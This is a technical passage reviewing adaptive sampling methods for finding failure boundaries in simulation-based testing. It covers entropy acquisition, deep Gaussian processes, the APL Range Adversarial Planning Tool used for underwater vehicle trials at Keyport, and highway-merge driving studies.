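A scenario fails if the output is above 0, which happens when x₁ + x₂ is below −4/3. The output is close to 1 in one corner of the square and close to −1 over most of the rest. Nearly all of the drop happens in a strip about a sixth as wide as the square.

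The failure region fills 22% of the space, and its boundary is a single straight line. Strictly speaking, lock-in can't occur here, because there is no second boundary to miss. The function instead tests whether a sampler covers the whole boundary.

### Why entropy never fills in

Booth and colleagues fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to 15 random runs of the plateau function and plotted the entropy along a line through the space. The highest peak was where the predicted value crossed the threshold, and a lower one was at the edge of the space, where the surrogate was uncertain. With many acquisition functions, runs at the first peak would lower it until the second became the highest. They write that entropy will never "in-fill" in this way.

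The sampler keeps refining the predicted boundary because entropy is always 1 bit there, whatever the standard deviation. The predicted value also changes continuously, so any path from a passing run to a failing one must cross the threshold somewhere, even if further runs move the crossing.

This is correct if the sampler finds the exact maximum over a continuous space and the surrogate predicts a clear pass or failure elsewhere, but it is less clear-cut in practice. At a point where a deterministic simulator has already been run, the standard deviation is zero, and so is the entropy unless the output is exactly on the threshold. But the predicted boundary now passes a short distance away, where the entropy is 1 bit. With one parameter, the runs keep narrowing the gap between the closest pass and the closest failure, much as in Dasgupta's four-group example. With two parameters, every point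 on the predicted boundary has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score doesn't favor spreading runs along it.

Most software also adds a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. Booth and colleagues use a millionth of the prior variance, so the standard deviation at a finished run is still about a thousandth of its prior value. If the output there is within that distance of the threshold, the entropy stays high and the rule can pick the same scenario again.

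Noise makes such repeats much more likely. Suppose the true output is 0.02 from the threshold and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. It takes about 25 runs of that scenario to bring the standard error down to 0.02 and the scenario's entropy down to 0.63, the score of candidate B, the scenario in untested space from the earlier example.

A finite list of candidates has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, about 20 of 1,000 random candidates had a higher entropy than B. On a fixed list, each candidate's entropy drops to zero once the simulator has run it, so the sampler reaches B after about 20 runs if the predicted boundary doesn't move. With a million candidates, it could take up to 20,000 runs. If the sampler draws a new list at every step, it may never run out of candidates close to the boundary. But Booth and colleagues point out that with a short list, most candidates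 have almost no entropy after the first few runs, and the choice becomes nearly random.

Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, tested a rule that ranks scenarios in the same order as entropy, with a million new candidates at each step. Their test function has two parameters and a boundary made of four stretches that meet at sharp corners. In nearly all runs, the rule failed to estimate the failure probability to the required accuracy within 200 samples. They suggest that it tends to get trapped in some of the failure regions. An equivalent rule estimated the probability to within 1% in the tests by Bect and colleagues, where the candidates came from a fixed pool.

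The two results are not directly comparable, because Moran and Morato required an error of 0.1% or 0.2%. A sampler could miss that target by mapping the corners poorly, without missing a whole stretch of the boundary. In one version of the problem, though, the surrogate's estimated uncertainty about the failure probability was low while the error was relatively large, which fits their explanation. The same rule did well on two models of vibrating systems, where the boundary was easier to find. On the eight-parameter model, it needed 138 samples on average, the fewest of the 11 rules they compared.

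### Flat areas and a steep drop

The surrogate causes a second difficulty. Fitting the plateau function requires a long length-scale on its flat parts and a short one in the drop, but an ordinary Gaussian process uses the same one for both. Booth and colleagues describe the result as a compromise that smooths the drop too much and the flat parts too little.

For example, suppose a scenario's nearest run is a tenth of the square's width away, measured at right angles to the boundary, and no other run is close enough to matter. Suppose also that the kernel is squared-exponential, with a length-scale of 0.3 of the width and a prior standard deviation of 1.

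| Position of the nearest run | Actual change in output | Standard deviation, ordinary | Standard deviation, warped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a flat part | almost 0 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| In the middle of the drop | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The ordinary surrogate gives 0.32 in both places, which is far too high on the flat part and too low in the drop. A sampler that relies on it may waste runs on flat areas and misplace the boundary.

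The last column shows what happens if distances in the drop are stretched to three times their length and distances on the flat parts shrink to a third. A deep Gaussian process learns a warping of this kind from the data. It has two layers:

wᵢ ~ N(0, K(X)), for each warped coordinate *i*

**y** | W ~ N(0, K(W))

The first layer turns the positions X of the runs into warped positions W. Booth and colleagues use as many warped coordinates as parameters, and each coordinate is a Gaussian process. The second layer is an ordinary Gaussian process that predicts the output from distances between warped positions. It can then use one length-scale for the whole warped space.

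The warping is not observed, so the software draws thousands of plausible warpings and makes a prediction with each. The combined variance is the average of the predictions' variances plus the variance of the predicted values, which makes the uncertainty greater when the predicted values differ between warpings. The measured outputs determine which warpings are plausible, so they affect the standard deviation even when the kernel parameters are fixed.

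This should help most at a boundary the sampler has already found, because the data support stretching the space only where runs have shown the output changing. If a narrow failure region inside a flat area has not been sampled, the warping may compress the space around it. In the example, that compression cuts the standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.11, which makes the sampler less likely to visit the region. Averaging over many warpings restores some of the uncertainty, but Booth and colleagues did not test this case.

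### Candidates in the gaps

Climbing to a peak of the entropy would be very slow with a deep Gaussian process, because every step of the climb would need a prediction from each of the thousands of warpings. Booth and colleagues use a list of candidates instead, which they build from the positions of the runs alone:

1. The sampler joins neighbouring runs with lines that do not cross, so that with two parameters they divide the space into triangles.
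2. It places one candidate at the centre of each triangle.
3. It places further candidates beyond the outermost runs, 90% of the way to the edge of the space, because failure boundaries often lie near the edges.
4. It calculates the entropy and the standard deviation at every candidate and discards any that another candidate beats on both.
5. It picks one of the remaining candidates at random, and the simulator runs it.

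With seven parameters, each "triangle" has eight corners, and there can be too many candidates to score. If so, the sampler scores only a subset. At least a tenth of the subset is taken from beside the runs whose outputs were closest to the threshold, and the rest is chosen at random.

The candidate with the largest standard deviation always survives step 4, even if its entropy is close to zero. If ten candidates survive each time, it has a 10% chance of being the next run, and the chance that the sampler passes over the most uncertain candidate 50 times in a row is about 0.5%. This keeps some exploration going no matter how many runs have gone to the known boundary, although a poor surrogate can still be wrong about where the uncertainty is largest. The rule also uses only the order of the candidates on each measure, so replacing the standard deviation with the variance would change nothing,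 whereas it can change the choice under the product rules of Bryan and colleagues.

Moran and Morato compared other ways of choosing among unbeaten candidates, using the distance of the predicted value from the threshold in place of entropy. A rule that always balanced uncertainty and closeness to the threshold evenly ranked last of 11 across six problems. A rule that started with the most uncertain candidates and moved towards those closest to the threshold over 50 steps ranked second. They did not test a random choice, which differs from a steady compromise because it sometimes picks an extreme candidate.

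### Gains from the surrogate and from the rule

Booth and colleagues ran their selection rule with both a deep Gaussian process and an ordinary one, so the difference in their results comes from the surrogate. They also fitted each surrogate to a Latin hypercube sample with the same total number of runs, to measure the gain from adaptive sampling. The table compares sensitivity.

| Problem | Parameters | Seeds | Total runs | Deep against ordinary, same rule | Adaptive against evenly spread runs |
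|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2 | 5 | 30 | deep higher | adaptive higher |
| Plateau | 5 | 20 | 150 | deep higher, by a wider margin | adaptive higher, with some exceptions |
| Cross-in-tray | 2 | 50 | 300 | deep clearly higher | adaptive higher |
| Airfoil | 7 | 100 | 500 | not tested | adaptive higher |

The exceptions on the five-parameter plateau came from a third sampler, which combined an ordinary Gaussian process with the entropy search of Cole and colleagues. Its runs sometimes clustered so much that they did worse than evenly spread runs.

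The gain from the new selection rule is harder to isolate. No test combined the deep Gaussian process with entropy alone. The two samplers with ordinary Gaussian processes used different rules, but they also estimated their length-scales differently, one by averaging over many plausible values and the other by maximum likelihood. On the cross-in-tray function, the plotted runs cluster tightly under the entropy search and cover the boundary better under the new rule, but the surrogates differed there too.

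The cross-in-tray function has four peaks, and the threshold contour surrounds them. In the function's usual form, the four areas inside the contour fill about 38% of the square. Fifty random seed points would miss any given area less than 1% of the time, so this test also measures how well a sampler maps known boundaries more than how well it finds new ones.

Booth and colleagues first compared the surrogates on 500 evenly spread runs of the airfoil simulation, and the deep Gaussian process predicted the output more accurately. They then used it with the new rule in ten searches, each with a different seed. After 200 runs, the adaptive searches had higher sensitivity than any surrogate fitted to 500 evenly spread runs, and they also labelled passing scenarios more accurately. Using fewer runs saved nearly 12 hours of computing.

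All the failures occurred at low angles of attack and high speeds, and most of the adaptive runs were at low angles. The sampler occasionally ran scenarios elsewhere and found no failures there. The airfoil may have only one failure region, in which case it was useful to concentrate runs on refining it.

Booth and colleagues expect their method to lose its advantage when the failure region is very small or the boundary is simple. In those cases, an ordinary Gaussian process may be enough, and Cole and colleagues' search may do better. Booth and colleagues also warn that a deep Gaussian process can overfit a smooth output, and that the triangulation becomes too slow beyond about eight parameters.

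### Refinement as a separate stage

Booth and Renganathan aim to estimate the probability of failure when the parameters vary at random. In their two-stage design, they stop looking for boundaries partway through and use the rest of the budget for refinement. On the test function with four failure regions, the estimate hardly changed after about 100 of 150 runs.

The first stage uses one of the boundary searches described above. The surrogate labels a large random sample of *M* scenarios, and the share it labels as failing is the estimate α. The sampler updates this estimate after every ten runs and ends the stage when two updates in a row are smaller than

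√(α(1 − α) / M)

This is the random error the estimate would have even if the simulator had labelled all *M* scenarios. The search must also have found a minimum number of failures, normally ten. In the second stage, the simulator runs the highest-entropy scenarios in the sample, and their true labels replace the surrogate's.

The second stage is designed to cluster runs around the predicted boundary. On three of four test functions, this gave better estimates than continuing the boundary search. On the fourth, which has four regions, the two approaches did about equally well. The two-stage estimates for that function were consistently within about 4% of the true probability, so the method is unlikely to have missed a region containing a substantial share of the failures.

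On the airfoil, Booth and Renganathan required 40 failures before the first stage could stop, and they repeated the procedure with new seeds. The first stage ended after 180 of 500 runs in one search and 160 in the other. The final estimates were 3.37 and 3.43 failures per 10,000 scenarios. They take this agreement as a sign of good calibration, but two searches that both missed a region could agree just as closely. The stopping rule can also be met when a region has been missed, because an undiscovered region doesn't disturb the estimate and the required failures can all come from one region. If the surrogate confidently predicts success in the missed region, the entropy there is close to zero and the second stage won't sample it.

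Booth and Renganathan also tried sampling every run, including the seeds, from the expected distribution of the parameters. Almost all the seeds landed in common conditions, where failures are rare. The first surrogates were very poor, and the later runs could not correct them.

### Exploring when no candidate looks promising

*Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments* describes a sampler that chooses at every step between separate rules for exploration and refinement. It searches for a scenario where several outputs reach their targets at once. By default, the sampler runs the scenario most likely to bring every output within a tolerance of its target. The tolerance is 90% of the largest miss in the best run so far, so it shrinks as the search gets closer.

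If no scenario has at least a 20% chance of meeting the tolerance, the sampler explores. It places candidates in the gaps between runs, discards any candidate if another has a higher standard deviation for every output, and picks one of the rest at random. In one test, raising the threshold to 70% led to many early exploratory runs that made no progress.

Such a limit would not work with entropy, because the highest score stays at 1 bit as long as the surrogate predicts a boundary anywhere. The joint probability, however, can fall everywhere at once, because the tolerance tightens and the outputs may not reach their targets together.

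The paper applies the method to the High-Speed Army Reference Vehicle, a research design for a fast flight vehicle with four movable fins. The sampler had to find angles for the two side fins at which the air neither pitches nor rolls the vehicle. Starting from five seeds, it consistently found them in fewer than 15 runs.

A long series of exploratory runs can also be a sign to stop testing. In a test with no solution, every run from about the tenth on was exploratory, and the paper suggests that a tester could reasonably stop after ten such runs in a row. But in a test with three solutions, the sampler found one and stopped without exploring the other two. The method is designed to find a single solution quickly, and the paper leaves finding all of them to future work.

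## Underwater vehicle tests with the Range Adversarial Planning Tool

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) have used an adaptive sampler to plan trials of a real underwater vehicle. Their software, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), searches a simulator for boundaries and recommends pairs of scenarios, one on each side of a boundary, to test in the water. The US Department of Defense, whose test ranges can run only a few live trials, funded the work.

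Mullins led the work on the algorithms and describes them in the dissertation that supplied the opening example of a vehicle and one obstacle. The tester lists the scenario parameters to vary and the scores that matter, such as whether the vehicle reached its goal and whether it returned home. Each combination of scores is a performance mode. RAPT looks for boundaries between modes, so a boundary may separate success from failure or one kind of failure from another.

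### Two scores built as products

The acquisition functions in earlier sections mostly look for places where the output crosses a threshold. RAPT instead looks for places where the output changes abruptly and there are few runs. One version uses a Gaussian process:

score = |∇μ|^*g* × σ^*v*

Here |∇μ| is the steepness of the predicted value and σ is the standard deviation. (Mullins calls σ the variance. If it is, *v* counts double.) The other version, called NNDV for nearest-neighbour density and variance, needs no Gaussian process:

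score = *s*^*g* × *d*^*v*

It takes the *K* runs closest to the candidate. The variance of their outputs is *s*, and their average distance from the candidate is *d*. If the outputs are categories, *s* is instead the share of pairs of these runs whose categories differ.

In both formulas, a larger *g* favours refinement and a larger *v* favours exploration. If *g* is zero, the score depends only on uncertainty or distance. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains that a sampler using such a score eventually samples the whole space evenly. If *v* is zero, the sampler ignores how many runs a place has already received. Mullins does not report the values he used.

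For example, suppose the outputs are pass or fail and the neighbour-based score uses six neighbours.

| Candidate's position | Neighbours | *s* | *d* | Score, *g* = 1, *v* = 1 | Score, *g* = 3, *v* = 1 | Score, *g* = 1, *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densely sampled boundary | 3 pass, 3 fail | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.0043 | 0.0002 |
| Thinly sampled boundary | 5 pass, 1 fails | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
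| Untested area | 6 pass | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal exponents, the sampler moves from the dense stretch to the thin one. Raising *g* to 3 keeps it on the dense stretch.

The untested area scores zero whatever the exponents, as long as *g* is above zero. A failure region there doesn't affect the score until a run lands inside it. If too few proposals score above zero to fill a batch, the sampler fills the rest with candidates tied at zero, in effect choosing them at random. But while a known boundary supplies enough positive scores to fill each batch, the sampler keeps choosing proposals near that boundary. An output that changes gradually avoids this problem, because neighbouring runs differ slightly even where they all pass.

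### A boundary that already has many runs

The two scores behave differently at a sheer jump. Suppose the output drops from 1 to 0 between two runs a distance *h* apart. As *h* shrinks, the neighbours' outputs still differ by 1, but the neighbours are closer to the candidate. With *v* = 1, halving *h* halves the neighbour-based score, so the sampler soon finds a higher-scoring candidate on a less densely sampled stretch.

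The Gaussian-process score falls more slowly, if at all. The predicted slope across a gap of width *h* is about 1/*h*, so it doubles when the gap halves. The standard deviation shrinks at a rate that depends on the kernel. Mullins uses a Matérn kernel with smoothness equal to half the number of parameters. If the kernel's length-scale stays fixed, the standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to *h* with two parameters and to *h*^1.5 with three.

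With two parameters and equal exponents, the two effects roughly cancel, so the score at the jump hardly changes however many runs the sampler adds. With three parameters, the score halves only when the gap shrinks to a quarter of its width. A gentle slope doesn't cause this problem, because the predicted slope settles at its true value while the standard deviation keeps falling.

The sampler can still move away from a jump because it scores only a limited number of random proposals, and fewer of them land in the gap as it narrows. With two parameters, raising *v* above *g* would also make the score fall.

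### Tests with known boundaries

Mullins compared both versions with evenly spread runs from a Sobol sequence and with LOLA-Voronoi. LOLA-Voronoi is an earlier adaptive method that also balances sampling in steep areas against sampling in sparsely covered ones, but it was designed to model the whole space accurately. One test function, Custom2D, has a continuous output with peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. The other two, Plates2D and Plates3D, divide the space into flat plates, each belonging to one of five categories. The table shows how many runs each method needed to cover 90% of the boundaries.

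| Method | Custom2D | Plates2D | Plates3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 800 | 1,100 | 26,200 |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 800 | 960 | no figure |
| Gaussian-process score | 700 | 600 | 21,300 |
| Neighbour-based score | 700 | 500 | 12,100 |

Mullins also lists coverage after a fixed number of runs, but those percentages contradict these counts. On Plates2D, the neighbour-based search covers 59% after 1,000 runs according to the percentages, but 90% after 500 according to the counts. The counts are probably more reliable, since they match his written account.

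In two dimensions, the share of runs close to a boundary began to fall once coverage was complete. Mullins concludes that the search had saturated the boundaries and started to explore the rest of the space. The sampler therefore did not get stuck refining one boundary in this test. However, part of the fall may have occurred simply because, as runs along a boundary get denser, the highest scores go to candidates slightly farther from it, where neighbouring runs are more spread out but still have different outcomes.

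A third dimension made the task much harder. The neighbour-based search needed more than 10,000 runs for 90% coverage, and the other methods had reached only about half that coverage by then. The Gaussian-process version placed its runs closer to the boundaries but covered less of them, as expected from a score that barely falls at a jump. It took 33 seconds to choose 3,000 runs on Plates3D, compared with two seconds for the neighbour-based search and 246 for LOLA-Voronoi.

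The plates fill the whole space, so their edges mostly join up. A sampler can follow one boundary to the next without crossing an area where all neighbouring samples have the same result. These functions are therefore a good test of whether a sampler spreads along a network of boundaries, but a weak test of whether it would find a small failure region surrounded by success.

### Parameters that seem not to matter

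A realistic mission has many parameters, and some have little effect. Mullins imitated this by adding up to ten parameters to Plates3D that did not affect the output. The extra parameters made the distances between runs almost meaningless, so after 10,000 runs the neighbour-based search had lost about 90% of its precision (the share of runs near a boundary) and did little better than the Sobol sequence.

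He therefore added a step that uses a classification tree to estimate each parameter's importance from the runs so far, then multiplies the parameter's range by that importance. Two scenarios that differ only in an unimportant parameter then count as close together. This scaled version, S-NDV, lost only about 15% of its precision.

Scaling could also hide a failure region. Suppose the position of a small obstacle matters only in one corner of the scenario space, and no run has yet failed there. The tree will assign that position low importance, and the sampler will treat scenarios with very different obstacle positions as near-duplicates. Setting a length-scale too long has a similar effect. None of the synthetic tests included a parameter that matters only in one region.

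### A mission with 18 parameters

The main simulation study used a mission that Mullins designed with test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. The vehicle had to survey three areas in order, surface in a transmission area during a set time window, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return to a recovery point. The 18 parameters included the transmission window, the positions of five obstacles, and the start time, which set the tidal current.

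Scoring the mission and safety separately as pass or fail gave four performance modes, with six types of boundary between them. The vehicle's software was deliberately designed to make poor decisions so that all four modes would occur. Mullins ran two searches, one using a Sobol sequence and one using S-NDV, each with a million scenarios in batches of 10,000.

S-NDV spread its runs more evenly among the types of boundary instead of concentrating on the most common type, which separated runs that failed only the mission from runs that failed both scores. That type's share of the boundary samples fell by 20%, while the numbers for the other types rose by at least 50%. The average distance from a run to the nearest boundary also fell by about 10%.

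Some of the pairs showed how the vehicle made decisions. In one scenario, a shorter transmission window made the vehicle give up on a barrier earlier and head for the transmission area. This saved enough fuel to complete the mission, but the vehicle later got trapped between the barriers and the no-go area and had to cross the no-go area to get home. With a slightly longer window, it stayed safe but failed the mission.

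Yet a search could sample all six types evenly and still miss a second, separate region of the same type. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues point out that a system with only two performance modes could have any number of boundaries. Because the scores were pass or fail, a missed region surrounded by runs with identical results would also have had a neighbour-based score of zero.

Mullins could not calculate coverage for this mission, and the number of runs was small for 18 parameters. A grid with two values of each parameter would take 262,144 runs, and a grid with three would take 387 million. Each search produced roughly 850,000 valid runs, which is much closer to the size of the two-value grid.

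### Noise spreads the runs out

Currents and navigation errors can make the same scenario succeed once and fail the next time. Mullins simulated this on Plates2D by blurring the boundaries, so that a run near one could return the category from either side. The neighbour-based search still found the right areas when the blur was moderate. Mullins tested blurs with standard deviations from 0 to 0.4, and at 0.35 the search spread its runs as evenly as the Sobol sequence.

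This happens because, once neighbours disagree everywhere, *s* is about the same for every candidate and only distance affects the ranking. Heavy noise can therefore end lock-in, but it also undermines boundary refinement.

Mullins also tested errors that could occur anywhere in the space. If each run has a 10% chance of returning a different category, at least one of six neighbours inside a uniform area will differ 47% of the time, and the search treats these areas as possible boundaries. Precision and coverage dropped steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10%, although the search still did better than the Sobol sequence.

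### Boundaries that the main scores conceal

A sampler can also miss a boundary because the scores it uses barely change there. To study noise in the vehicle simulator, Mullins ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one of them, the vehicle sometimes decided that it lacked the fuel to travel against the tide and turned back early. The testers wanted to find this kind of decision, but the variance of the mission's pass-or-fail score was lower there than elsewhere. Only the closest distance to the survey area, a continuous measure, varied sharply.

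Mullins uses the term "sub-boundaries" for boundaries between finer behaviours. When the search used only the overall mission and safety scores, it concentrated runs at the main boundaries and sampled the areas between them sparsely. He warns that the adaptive search can make sub-boundaries harder to find. This resembles lock-in, except that the neglected boundaries don't appear in the scores at all.

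Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) write in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* that using more scores raises the chance of finding every boundary but dilutes the search. They recommend searching with a few scores and analysing the others afterwards. That analysis can reveal a sub-boundary between existing runs, but it can't add runs where the search made none. Mullins therefore proposes a second round of simulations around any sub-boundary of interest.

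### Trials at Keyport

In November 2017, the APL team tested RAPT's results at Keyport on an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 metres long. They first simplified the mission to 13 parameters. The team removed three small obstacles because a sensitivity analysis had suggested that they rarely changed the vehicle's behaviour. After that, the search could not find any failure that depended on those obstacles, however many runs it made.

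The team generated 150,000 scenarios, with 30,000 spread over the whole space and 120,000 chosen adaptively. About 123,000 ran successfully. The vehicle completed the mission in 93% of those runs but broke a safety rule in 57%. The team had time for only 24 trials in the water, so it chose five pairs of scenarios, with each pair on a different sub-boundary.

Before the trials, another 2,000 simulations around each chosen scenario revealed sub-boundaries that the first search had missed near three of the five pairs. One pair had seemed to be 0.247 from the nearest sub-boundary, with each parameter scaled from 0 to 1, but the extra simulations revealed one within 0.05 of both scenarios.

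| Behaviour under test | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area to reach a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandoning a waypoint near a no-go area | Waypoint behaviour matched, but the rest of the path differed |
| Cutting the survey short to transmit on time | Boundary appeared after the team adjusted the scenarios |
| Returning to finish the survey after transmitting | Boundary appeared after the team reduced the starting battery level |
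| Transmitting before finishing the survey | Matched the simulation, with one run of each scenario |

The adjustments were necessary because the real currents were almost unrelated to the tidal data in the simulator, and the vehicle's speed also differed. These differences shifted the boundaries, so both scenarios of a pair could end up on the same side of a boundary. The team had learned from the extra simulations that this might happen and had prepared modified scenarios with a wider gap between the two in each pair.

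### What a successful trial leaves untested

The trials are good evidence that the five boundaries exist on the real vehicle. But the team chose every trial from boundaries it had already found, so the trials can't be used to estimate how many others the search missed. The sampler could have passed the same trials even if there were 50 boundaries and it had found only five.

The extra simulations come closer to such an estimate. They revealed new sub-boundaries near most of the pairs, even after about 123,000 runs. But they covered only the areas around ten chosen scenarios, in parts of the space the search had picked out as interesting. The number of missed boundaries elsewhere could be higher or lower.

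The 30,000 spread-out runs offer some protection against missing a failure region. If all of them had been independent, uniform and valid, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one landing in a given region that filled 0.01% of the space. But because 57% of runs broke a safety rule, a single failure there would hardly have stood out, and the team would have needed other runs nearby to recognize it as part of a separate region.

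For a fairer check, testers could set aside a random sample of scenarios before the search and run them only afterwards. If the surrogate predicted success for some scenarios that failed, the testers would know it had missed something and could estimate how much. The check could still easily miss very small failure regions, and it would cover only failures the simulator can reproduce.

### Later work on marine vehicles

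UST Media, a trade publisher, lists RAPT among the testing tools already in use. The clearest successor to its search method comes from one of its developers. Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, tested software that steers a 29-foot boat around other vessels. His score adds its terms instead of multiplying them:

score = (average distance to the nearest runs) + 5 × (1 − predicted performance) + 4 × (width of the 95% prediction interval)

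Performance ranges from 0 to 1, and the surrogate is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Because the score is a sum of terms, an untested area keeps a positive score even if all the neighbouring runs passed.

The heavy weight on predicted failure could still keep the search inside a known failure region. Suppose a candidate there has a predicted performance of 0.2, an interval 0.2 wide and an average distance of 0.05. Its score is 4.85. A candidate in an untested area, with a predicted performance of 0.95, an interval 0.1 wide and a distance of 0.5, scores only 1.15. Stankiewicz chooses scenarios at random with probabilities proportional to their scores, so the second candidate is about a quarter as likely to be chosen as the first. If the sampler always ran the highest-scoring candidate, it would ignore the untested area.

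The tests used 3,000 scenarios with three parameters, 7,000 with five and 14,000 with seven. The three-parameter search gave a much fuller picture of the boat's failures than 64 scenarios written by experts, including former ship captains. But the comparison favours the search, because even 3,000 random scenarios would have covered far more of the parameter space than 64.

*Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (Stankiewicz and Kobilarov, 2021) addresses the related problem of software updates that make a vehicle perform worse. In the method described in Stankiewicz's dissertation, one surrogate is fitted to runs of the old software and another to runs of the new. Each surrogate then predicts how its software would perform in the scenarios used to test the other. The comparison can't reveal a new failure region if neither the old nor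 the new software was run there.

Johns Hopkins APL has since announced a Performance Analysis Toolset, which measures how well uncrewed surface vessels follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. Better scores could reveal boundaries that a pass-or-fail result would miss, but a sampler would still have to choose scenarios near them.

*White paper* (August 2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, suggests adapting OpenSBT, an open-source framework that engineers have used to test automatic emergency braking. The adapted framework would search for jamming or spoofing that makes a drone's navigation fail, instead of traffic situations that bring a car close to a collision. Mullins had avoided searches that optimize a single objective of this kind, because they tend to refine one region and explore too little of the rest.

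## Driving simulations with known failure regions

Nobody knows how many boundaries the naval tool missed, because nobody had mapped the true ones. Some driving simulations are fast enough that researchers can spread thousands of runs over the whole scenario space. The failures in those runs form a reference map, which researchers can compare with a sampler's results to see which regions it missed.

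### A highway merge with three failure regions

Wang and colleagues, whose coverage measure appeared earlier, simulated an automated car joining a highway from a ramp while another car approaches on the main lane. Each scenario sets the other car's starting position and speed, and how its driver behaves.

A level-0 driver keeps a constant speed. A level-1 driver responds as well as it can to a merging car that ignores it. A level-2 driver assumes the merging car will respond too, and has an extra parameter that ranges from selfish to almost fully altruistic. In one run, the automated car crashed into a level-2 driver's car because each was trying to let the other go first.

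Each run's performance score combines a crash penalty, a safety score and a score for completing the merge. A score below −500 means a collision, which counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues tested two designs of the automated car, the second of which reacts faster. Each sampler had 400 runs per combination of design and driver. The reference maps used 10,000 uniform random runs for level-0 and level-1 drivers and 20,000 for level-2 drivers. A map built from 10,000 runs would still miss a region filling 0.03% of the space about 5% of the time.

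### Two scores for each candidate

For each type of driver, the Gaussian-process sampler works in batches of 20:

1. It draws the first batch uniformly at random.
2. It fits a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel to all the performance scores so far, estimating the parameters by maximum likelihood.
3. It draws many random candidates and gives each one a refinement score and an exploration score.
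4. It fills part of the next batch with the best candidates for refinement and the rest with the best for exploration.
5. After each batch, it multiplies the share reserved for exploration by a constant between 0.9 and 1.

Both scores have the form

score = μ^*a* × σ^*b*

where σ is the variance, not the standard deviation. The refinement score has *a* larger than *b*, and the exploration score has *b* larger than *a*. Since low performance means failure, μ presumably measures how badly the surrogate expects the car to perform.

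For example, suppose the exponents are 2 and 1 for refinement and 1 and 2 for exploration.

| Candidate | Expected badness | Variance | Refinement score | Exploration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure region, few runs | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Known failure region, many runs | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Untested area | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

At first, the refinement score favours the known region and the exploration score favours the untested area. As runs accumulate in the known region, the variance there falls, and eventually both scores favour the untested area.

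### Regions found in 400 runs

The coverage measure uses balls of radius 0.05 around failing runs, with each parameter scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows each method's coverage as a share of the reference map's coverage, measured the same way.

| Driver and car design | Uniform random | Simulated annealing | Subset simulation | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, first design | 17% | 38% | 64% | 78% |
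| Level 1, second design | 17% | 22% | 52% | 69% |
| Level 2, second design | 0% | 8% | 26% | 44% |

With the level-1 driver, the reference map had three separate failure regions. Uniform sampling found one of them, with very few failing runs. Simulated annealing moves step by step to nearby scenarios, mostly towards worse performance and occasionally towards better. It also found just one region, and many of its runs clustered around a single low point.

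Subset simulation and the Gaussian-process sampler both found all three regions, and the Gaussian-process sampler traced their shapes better. Subset simulation works in stages, keeping the worst-performing scenarios from each stage and generating new ones near them. It can follow several regions at once, but it may lose a region if it keeps none of that region's scenarios. With the level-2 driver, subset simulation found only one of two widely separated regions, while the Gaussian-process sampler found both.

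Wang and colleagues report one coverage figure per method and combination, and don't report how much coverage varies across repeated searches. Their results show that the Gaussian-process sampler can find all the regions, but not how reliably it does so.

### Why the sampler did not get stuck

The first 20 runs probably don't explain the sampler's success. Uniform sampling found very few failures with the level-1 driver, so the three regions together may fill only about 1% of the space. If so, 20 random runs would miss all three about 82% of the time.

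The performance score probably helped more. It includes a safety score as well as the crash penalty, so near misses can guide the surrogate towards a crash region before any run lands inside it.

The scoring rule also discourages repeated sampling of the same failure region, because multiplying by the variance lowers the score of a region that is already well sampled. The sampler also reserves part of every batch for exploration. If that part starts at half and shrinks as fast as the method allows, about 78 of the 380 runs after the first batch are still exploratory. The sampler can still miss a failure region, because a confident prediction of good performance there can bring both scores close to zero.

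The small number of parameters helped too. With level-0 and level-1 drivers, only the other car's position and speed vary, and 400 runs would form a 20-by-20 grid. The level-2 driver adds a third parameter, so the same number of runs allows only about seven values of each. Failures were also rarer with the level-2 driver, and the Gaussian-process sampler's coverage fell to 44%.

When all three types of driver are in the test, the sampler also has to divide each batch between them. It gives more runs to the types that produced a higher share of failures in the previous batch:

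share for driver *k* = exp(ξU*ₖ*) / Σ exp(ξU*ⱼ*)

where U*ₖ* is the share of driver *k*'s runs that failed and ξ controls how strongly the sampler favours failures. If the failure shares are 0%, 10% and 50% and ξ is 5, a batch of 40 is split into about 3, 4 and 33 runs. In a test with 800 runs, the level-1 driver's share grew and the level-0 driver's share shrank, because no level-0 runs had failed. The formula never cuts a share to exactly zero, but a small failure region could go unnoticed for a long time with only three runs per batch.

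### Concentration on the worst failure

Simulated annealing's runs cluster for a different reason than lock-in, although the result looks similar. Simulated annealing is an optimizer, so it searches for the lowest performance score. Once it has found a severe crash, a second region with milder crashes doesn't improve on that score, so it may leave the second region even after finding it. A boundary sampler's objective doesn't favor one region in this way, because its target includes every crossing of the threshold.

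Boundary samplers and optimizers therefore need different remedies. A more accurate length-scale can help a boundary sampler leave a boundary it keeps refining by restoring uncertainty in places it has ignored. But an optimizer with a perfectly accurate surrogate would go to the single worst scenario. More runs lower the straddle score along a known boundary, but they may make an optimizer cluster more tightly. Optimizers cluster samples around the most severe failures, while boundary samplers cluster them along the edge of a failure region.

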